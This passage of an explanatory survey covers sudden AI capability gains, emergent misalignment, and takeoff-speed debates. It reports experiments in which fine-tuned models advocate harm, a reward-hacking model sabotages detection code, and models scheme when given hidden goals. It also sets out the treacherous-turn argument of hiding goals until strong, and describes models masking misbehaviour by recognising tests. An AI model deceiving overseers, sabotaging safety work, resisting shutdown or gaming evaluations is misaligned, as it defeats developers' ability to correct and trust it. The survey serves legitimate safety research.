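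A score near zero on a four-option exam is much worse than guessing. Those runs had not learned to answer in the required form, so the gap between the clusters mostly reflects the exam format rather than knowledge of the 57 subjects. The gap is still a real difference in behaviour, and it also appeared in the loss on the answers. The pretraining loss of the same kind of model showed no clusters across 80 runs.

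If frontier models behave in the same way, a developer who trains a single large model sees only one draw from the distribution. The absence of an ability would not prove that the model is too small, since another run of the same size might have acquired it. The jump might be partly due to luck if a slightly larger successor has the ability.

### What changes inside the network

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when during training an ability appears. The study uses Pythia, a family of small open language models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

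In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in its input. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps. A strict scoring rule can't explain this jump, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

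The researchers traced the jump to the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token that the model should copy. Together, these two kinds of head can form an induction head. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". Olsson and colleagues (2022) had already linked the formation of induction heads to a sharp improvement in how well language models learn from examples in their input.

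To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the checkpoint from just before the jump but replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the older network could evidently already use the information that the heads had not been selecting. The same method worked on three other tasks, including one in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

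Experiments with an artificial task suggest why such learning is abrupt. A small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each of which was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1s. Knowing only two of the three bits is no better than guessing, so finding some of the right inputs barely improves the network's predictions. The training loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. One step that the researchers examined closely coincided with two attention heads learning to attend to the right inputs for one output bit. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right inputs from the beginning, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

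This is the clearest evidence that a mechanism inside a language model can form suddenly and give the model an ability. But the abilities are basic, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models gain more sophisticated ones in the same way.

### Grokking

In the Pythia runs, the ability appeared when the network first developed a working mechanism. In grokking, a network already answers its training examples correctly and learns the general rule only much later. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses grokking together with the mirage argument and cites the original experiments by Power and colleagues (2022). They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In their best-known example, the network got nearly all its training examples right within about 1,000 steps, but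 took close to a million steps to do equally well on examples it had not seen.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that a network trained to add two numbers modulo 113 learned gradually, even though its test accuracy barely changed for a long period and then rose suddenly. They took the trained network apart and found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation. They then measured how much of this method the network had built at each point in training.

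One of their measures was the loss the network would have if only the rotation method contributed to its answers. This loss fell well before test accuracy rose. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, so the network eventually shed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with its performance on new examples. Test accuracy jumped during this last phase, when the rotation method was already in place.

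Nanda and colleagues called these hidden quantities progress measures. The measures are strong evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. But the researchers could define them only after working out the algorithm that the trained model had learned. This is much harder to do for a large model, and impossible for an ability that no model has yet learned.

### A hidden Markov model of training

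In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden structure in training without first working out what the network had learned. They used a hidden Markov model, the kind that Hamilton applied to recessions, but fitted it to 14 statistics of the network's weights at each checkpoint instead of quarterly economic growth. These statistics included the weights' mean, variance and overall size (the L2 norm). Each hidden state represented a stage of training and had its own typical values for the statistics.

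The researchers fitted the model to 40 training runs for each task and used the BIC to choose the number of states. The fitted model maps the routes that training can take. In modular addition, every run started in the same state, in which the network memorised its training examples, but the runs took different routes to the state in which it had learned the general rule. The fastest runs went there directly. Others visited one or two extra states first, and some of these finished thousands of passes through the data later.

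The routes already differed at the first transition, right after memorisation and before the jump in test accuracy. The overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations on the direct route, but fell either too little (0.6) or too much (2.1) on the slower routes.

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some successful runs skip it and if more time in it goes with slower learning. They used the share of time that each run spent in each state to estimate when the run would pass a set level of accuracy on unseen examples:

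| Task | Do routes differ between runs? | Variation in learning time explained |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | 98% |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | Yes | 96% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | No | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 without two stabilising components | Yes | 91% |

The calculation uses the whole run, including what happened after the network had learned the task, so these are not forecasts. Part of the close fit is almost automatic, since a run that spends longer in the early states has less time left for the final one. The useful finding is that the delays occur mainly in particular states that other runs avoid.

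The detours also depended on the training method. When the researchers added a standard component that keeps signals inside the network at a similar scale, and used smaller batches of examples, the network learned modular addition about 30 times faster. All runs then followed the same route, and most of the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared. Conversely, when they removed stabilising components from an image classifier, some runs took a slower route that needed about 7,300 steps on average, compared with 3,500 for the fast one. Learning the arithmetic therefore didn't require grokking, which in these experiments was largely a result of unstable training.

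A regime-switching model has to divide training into discrete states even if the change is gradual, as it does with economic data. In ordinary image classification, all 40 training runs passed through the same states in the same order while the weights steadily became more spread out. The boundaries between those states are probably just convenient places to divide a smooth process.

### Score, behaviour and mechanism

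Whether an ability appears suddenly depends on whether one looks at the score, the behaviour or the mechanism behind it. GPT-3's sudden improvement on long sums is mostly an effect of the scoring, since the same answers improve smoothly when measured by edit distance. In grokking, the network does suddenly start to answer new questions correctly, but the mechanism forms gradually. In the Pythia models, the mechanism and the behaviour changed together within a small part of training.

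A sudden jump can occur in a model's score, in its behaviour, or in the mechanism behind that behaviour, and each case calls for a different response. If only the score jumps, a finer score or a longer test will show the gradual progress. If the behaviour jumps, scores based on the model's answers may give little warning, so researchers have to examine the network itself. If the mechanism also forms abruptly, they may find little until shortly before the ability appears. A user who needs exact answers may not notice any difference between the three cases.

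Sudden changes in mechanism are compatible with a smooth overall trend. Michaud and colleagues propose that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times. If 10,000 skills contributed equally to the fall in loss, each would account for 0.01% of it, and the total would look smooth. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for this idea. It would also explain why Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of MMLU results but only one cluster of pretraining losses.

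Models gain some narrow abilities suddenly, at least when the models are small and the abilities simple. But this gives little reason to expect sudden jumps in a broad measure such as the ECI, which would jump only if models gained many skills at about the same time, or gained one skill whose absence had been holding back performance on many different tasks.

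## Can a model's alignment change suddenly?

Researchers can study changes in alignment much as they study changes in ability, by testing a model at different points in its training. The best-known experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by altering its weights, whereas the older theoretical arguments mostly concern a model whose behaviour changes while its aims stay the same.

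### Misalignment from insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it told users to electrocute themselves, and in others it advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

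A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule is meant to exclude gibberish from a model that the fine-tuning has merely damaged.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls in which fine-tuning did not make the model misaligned. One used secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the user's request explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, and the intention that the exchange implies seems to matter too.

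The effect appears in many models, but its size varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

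A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers stayed near zero. Qwen's low score may not mean it is robust, because the fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Training on insecure code, the original dataset, produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in these models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

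### Looking for a turning point

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to find when the change happens. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. The team switched the training data from insecure code to bad medical, financial and sports advice, which produced more misalignment and more coherent answers. To make the change easy to follow, they froze the model's weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny add-on that can push the model's internal signals in just one direction.

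That direction is a vector, v, which moves as training proceeds. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure whether it turns at step t:

turning = cosine similarity of (v at step t−5 minus v at step t) and (v at step t+5 minus v at step t)

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn, and +1 if it reverses completely. Turner and colleagues found an abrupt turn close to a peak in the gradient norm, the size of the correction the training algorithm calculates at each step. They reported that misaligned behaviour emerged in the same narrow window, most clearly when they amplified the adapter's effect.

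Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. This model also became misaligned, and the vector turned sharply near step 200, but the turn did not match the misalignment scores. When they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, the vector turned many times, whether behaviour was getting better or worse. This failure to replicate the turning point is not conclusive, because it covers one model and the paper seems to compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a larger adapter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that such internal results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. So the turn may be real in Turner's setup but not a general sign of misalignment.

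Rao and colleagues also found what looked like a sudden recovery. About 40 examples of good advice realigned the model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the examples of good advice were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

### Is the change in behaviour abrupt?

Physicists describe a transition with an order parameter, a number that is small in one regime and large in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it is not the measure one is trying to explain. If only the test score jumps, the jump may be a property of the test.

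Arnold and Lörch (2025) used statistical measures to compare a model's answers at different points in fine-tuning. A large difference between neighbouring checkpoints marks a transition, and the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for. They then described possible order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, had a language model score the answers on each one, and calculated how much of the total change each captured. Behaviour changed after the gradient norm peaked, so the peak doesn't show when the behavioural change happened, although it could be a useful warning if it reliably came first.

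Internal warnings can also be false alarms. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models, to prefer harmful medical advice. After 10 of the 63 training steps, its internal representations of sound and harmful answers had moved much closer together, yet it preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of test pairs, compared with 88% at the end of training. But the representations also converged in a control model that learned to prefer the politer of two sound answers, and that model ended up preferring the harmful answer in only about 10% of pairs. Someone who checked these two measures at step 10 could hardly have told whether a model was being trained to prefer harmful answers or polite ones.

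Other evidence points to gradual change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the training examples fell. On such a curve, each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so the rise in misalignment can look abrupt when plotted against training steps.

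A steady internal change can also produce a rapid change in behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer, and the probability of the bad one is σ(g), where g is the model's internal preference for it. If g rises by one unit every 20 steps, from −5 to 5, the probability behaves as follows:

| Step | g | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 60 | −2 | 12% |
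| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 140 | 2 | 88% |
| 200 | 5 | 99.3% |

About three quarters of the change happens between steps 60 and 140, although the preference shifts at a constant rate throughout. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes a sharp jump in a small language model to a smooth crossing of this kind of curve rather than a true phase transition.

Infrequent testing can also make a gradual change look like a jump, and these training runs are short. Puri and Prakash's run used only 1,000 pairs of answers.

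### Learning to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, showed that misalignment can also arise without anyone training a model on bad answers. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a grader usually runs tests on the model's program. A model can sometimes earn full marks with a trick, such as making the program exit early with a code that the grader counts as success. This is called reward hacking. The researchers gave a model extra text describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking.

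As soon as the model learned to cheat, it scored sharply worse on all the researchers' misalignment tests, even though the training hadn't rewarded those other behaviours. When the researchers asked the finished model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. The experiment is the strongest experimental evidence that alignment can worsen suddenly in something close to real training. The cause was visible, since a developer tracking the rate of cheating would have seen it climb. Because the researchers had described the tricks to the model, the experiment can't show how often this would happen in an ordinary run.

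Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks prevented most of the wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated. The teaching control in the insecure-code experiment had a similar effect.

Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning in open-weight models. Puri and Prakash report that, after a short warm-up to start the learning, the misalignment was stronger than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Even rewards that seemed harmless produced emergent misalignment.

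### A new disposition or a new situation?

A model's disposition here means the rule that connects the situations it meets to what it does in them. If a model starts to behave badly, either its disposition has changed or it has met a situation that the tests didn't include. Developers who have kept an earlier checkpoint can often find out which by testing it in the new situation. If the earlier checkpoint behaves just as badly, the bad behavior was already part of its disposition.

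In the fine-tuning experiments, the questions stay the same and only the weights change, so the model's disposition has changed. Giordani thinks the resulting disposition is less new than it seems. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the training in good behaviour that came after pretraining, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen model and found that the base and misaligned versions both assigned a far higher probability than the aligned version to the answer "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me".

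Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on many more questions by checking whether misaligned models did worst on the same questions as their base models. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the base model's tendencies explain less than a tenth of the variation. Erosion may contribute, but the fine-tuning data clearly matter as well.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict before fine-tuning which questions would draw misaligned answers. They measured how close each question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment, using the layer that worked best for each model. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code,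 cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

A fixed disposition can also go unnoticed until a particular situation triggers it. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned only when the trigger was present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that common remedies can create the same pattern by accident: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, retraining the model on good examples afterwards, or using a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as something the user asked for. The model could then pass standard tests but still become broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to guess in advance.

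### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more deliberate version in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system has a final goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. It understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if it pursued that goal openly.
3. While it is weak, it therefore serves the goal best by behaving well.
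4. It may later become strong enough that its developers can no longer stop it.

Bostrom concludes that a misaligned system that hides its goal would behave well until it was strong enough to act on that goal, and then turn on its developers without warning. A long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that a system is aligned, because a misaligned system could produce the same record.

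The turn can happen without deception. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the best method available is to do useful work. Once the system is capable enough, it finds that it can achieve the same goal better by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

The researcher Ben Goertzel has objected that a system would probably be bad at hiding its goals before it became good at it, so developers would see clumsy attempts at deception, which he calls a "sordid stumble". This objection is strong if abilities grow gradually and people act on what they see, but weaker if developers only train away the visible failures, since that could also reward better concealment.

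Another reply is that ordinary training may never produce the hidden goal in the first premise. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted. When the prompt gave them a hidden goal or strongly encouraged them to act independently, they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. This suggests that the argument depends heavily on the first premise, because models that lack a conflicting goal can sometimes act on one they are given. The results are good evidence about these models, but later models might still develop such a goal.

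### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a different argument in 2022, which doesn't require the system to plan a deception:

1. At some point, an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond the tasks on which it trained.
2. Good reasoning works in many fields, and the world corrects a system that reasons badly. Nothing comparable corrects a system whose aims are wrong.
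3. The methods that kept weaker systems aligned will therefore fail when the system enters unfamiliar territory.

Soares argues that an AI's capability could jump suddenly while its alignment fails to keep up, just when failure is most dangerous. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did not make people directly want as many as possible, so when humans became capable enough to invent contraception, they used it.

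Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in 2023 that the comparison with human evolution is misleading. Human abilities leapt ahead because culture let people pass on what they had learned during their lives, which genes could hardly do. AI training acts directly on what a model learns, so it has no similar bottleneck to remove. This is a good objection to using evolution as evidence, although abilities could still leap for another reason. Krakovna and three colleagues argued in 2022 that if a model already had the right aims and understood its situation before the leap, it would have a reason to preserve those aims.

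Emergent misalignment gives each side some support. It shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the training task, which counts against the idea that only capabilities generalise that far. But Li and colleagues found that the effect weakens as inputs become less like the training examples. If good behaviour weakens in the same way, alignment training would be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that worry Soares.

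### Why an alignment score can stay flat

A test can miss a change of disposition if it measures the wrong behaviour. In Domingues's study, fine-tuning on the insecure code gave a score of zero on the original eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics also gave a score of zero but increased deception by 0.31. The eight questions are a fair guide to the overall amount of misalignment, with a correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to the form it takes. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

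A test can also miss a disposition that a model has had from the start, because no safe test can give the model real power to escape its developers' control. Developers can only simulate that situation, and the simulation works only if the model doesn't recognize it as one. But METR reported in November 2026 that recent models increasingly do recognize it.

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, and misbehaves at rate r the rest of the time, then:

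measured rate = (1 − q) × r

Suppose a model recognises 20% of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If its successor recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves 40% of the time otherwise, the measured rate is still 8%, although the successor misbehaves four times as often in real use. Developers can't correct the score unless they know what share of tests the model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it. Testing in real working environments can help. Krakovna and colleagues found that Gemini models seldom suspected a test in Google's own code, and that when they did, the added prompts were usually the cause.

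### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, 1,000 tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it, but developers should expect about 100 cases in 100 million uses. Passing all 1,000 tests rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. A model could therefore seem to turn bad soon after release just because more people were using it.

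Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, they estimated the probability, p, that it would. A prompt that fails to produce one today may still have a p of 0.1%. They converted each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the scores of the most dangerous prompts should rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. In an invented example, a developer has measured the first two rows of this table and forecasts the others:

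| How rare the prompt is | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

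They also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice scenarios. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had yet made that choice the likelier one.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. It also describes one fixed model. A developer can use it to predict that more use of the same kind will uncover a rare failure, but not to predict what the model will do after further fine-tuning or in a kind of situation the test never sampled.

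## Why do researchers disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth?

Researchers disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth long before there were trends in AI capability to fit. Much of the disagreement concerns takeoff, the period in which AI would go from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Some researchers expect takeoff to begin with little warning and last days or weeks, while others expect years of increasingly dramatic change first. They mainly disagree about whether powerful AI depends on a few missing insights and what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

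### One insight or many small ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled world output as a series of growth modes, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a central subject was the likelihood of a "hard takeoff", nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the last insight it needed and build an AI that could improve its own design. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next, so it could overtake the rest of the world before anyone reacted.

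Hanson expected AI ability to come from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which competing organisations would develop, sell and copy. This would keep any single project from getting far ahead. An economist writing for Econlib agreed that any superintelligence would arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson calculated that the next growth mode could double world output every week or two, but he doubted that such a change could start and finish inside one project.

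By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had contradicted Hanson. DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in computer Go, and a single network, GPT-3, could do many kinds of tasks. Both cases are evidence against the idea that each ability needs its own tool. They are weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff, because a general system can still improve gradually.

### The slightly worse version

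The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (not the economist who doubted the post-war break in US output) renewed the case for smoothness in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so it usually comes first.
2. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect.
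3. Before AI makes the economy grow by 100% a year, it will therefore make it grow by, say, 50% a year, probably years earlier.

Competition supports the first premise. If a developer can raise a huge sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker one and made enormous profits. Large gains are also easiest to find where few people have looked, and Christiano expected companies to be spending so heavily by the time AI became transformative that few easy gains would remain.

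Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't simply slower versions of it. His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or shrinks depending on how many new fissions each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction averaging 0.999 new fissions per fission has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while one averaging 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

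These examples show that small changes can have abrupt effects, but not that AI has such a threshold. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were a jump and calls them the biggest exception to his rule. He says that equally strong arguments about AI would largely persuade him, but that he hasn't found any. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

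### From chimpanzees to humans

Both men consider human evolution an important test case. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have had far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip hand axes and outwit one another, and people with much the same brains later designed nuclear power plants. He argues that if a modest change in brain design once produced so much generality, AI developers could come across a similar change.

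Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. The historical record gives this some support, since AI Impacts found far more jumps in features that were not a product's main purpose than in features that were.

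Yudkowsky thinks this is irrelevant because, whatever evolution was selecting for, its result shows that a small change can unlock many abilities at once. He seems right that this is possible, but the example gives little evidence about how likely developers are to find such a change, or whether weaker general systems would come first. Much of the human leap also came from culture, as Quintin Pope argued, so the size of that leap is a poor measure of how much brains changed.

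### A test in world output

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with less than 4% in the first two decades of this century.

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another that most likely fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though figures for those millennia are very uncertain. The industrial revolution clearly counts as slow by this standard, so a change can pass Christiano's test for a slow change and still transform the world.

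Yudkowsky doubts that the four-year doubling will happen. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth near its usual rate until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore them. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly speeds up the vaccine's approval. Ordinary growth figures are therefore compatible with both views until late in the process. World output has not yet doubled in four years, so takeoff has not begun by this definition. The steady rise of AI scores so far is therefore only weak evidence about how takeoff will go.

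### Continuous progress can be fast

A continuous curve has no gaps, but it can still be steep. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He compared the extra effective compute this would require with how fast developers add it. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

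| Case | Increase needed | Increase per year | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8 powers of ten | 0.5 powers of ten | 16 years |
| Median | 3.5 powers of ten | 1.3 powers of ten | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 power of ten | 2 powers of ten | 6 months |

None of the cases includes a jump, but if AI went from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in six months, almost everyone would call the change sudden.

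Christiano also expects progress to accelerate. In 2021 he described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into one year. So he and Yudkowsky can both expect extremely fast progress eventually, but they disagree about how much AI will change the world before then, and therefore about how much warning people will get.

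### When AI does the research

A change of regime could also happen without anyone discovering a missing insight. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model.

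In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

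Eth and Davidson describe this balance with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. One software doubling therefore multiplies the total by 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

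If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take:

| Software doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 15 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 11 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times as long | the same | 0.71 times as long | 0.63 times as long |

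Progress slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1, but software never jumps in either case. The acceleration could not last forever, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware. Software could also improve a lot while progress is slowing down. With r at 0.7, it would improve 32-fold in about ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of progress in 2025 from software and hardware together.

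### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software efficiency and human research effort have grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise the figure for AI to between 1 and 4 because these estimates leave out many gains from new abilities and from improvements made after training.

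Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Both ends of the range are a factor of two from the threshold of 1, so the historical data do little to settle the matter. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

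Whether AI progress will be smooth depends heavily on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But some algorithms may show their advantages only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading developers for 2014–2024 to estimate how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. The two versions of their model gave divergent results.

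Training time is another obstacle, since a new frontier model can take months to train. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. But developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which would leave less for making the models stronger. Davidson estimates that, with retraining, getting from the first fully automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI would take one to three times as long. By this estimate, training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

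### How strong is the feedback now?

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that builds its successor alone. In a July 2026 note, METR therefore prefers to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of compute, stopped growing.

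The note introduces work by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who express the condition as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Their estimate of the third term implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

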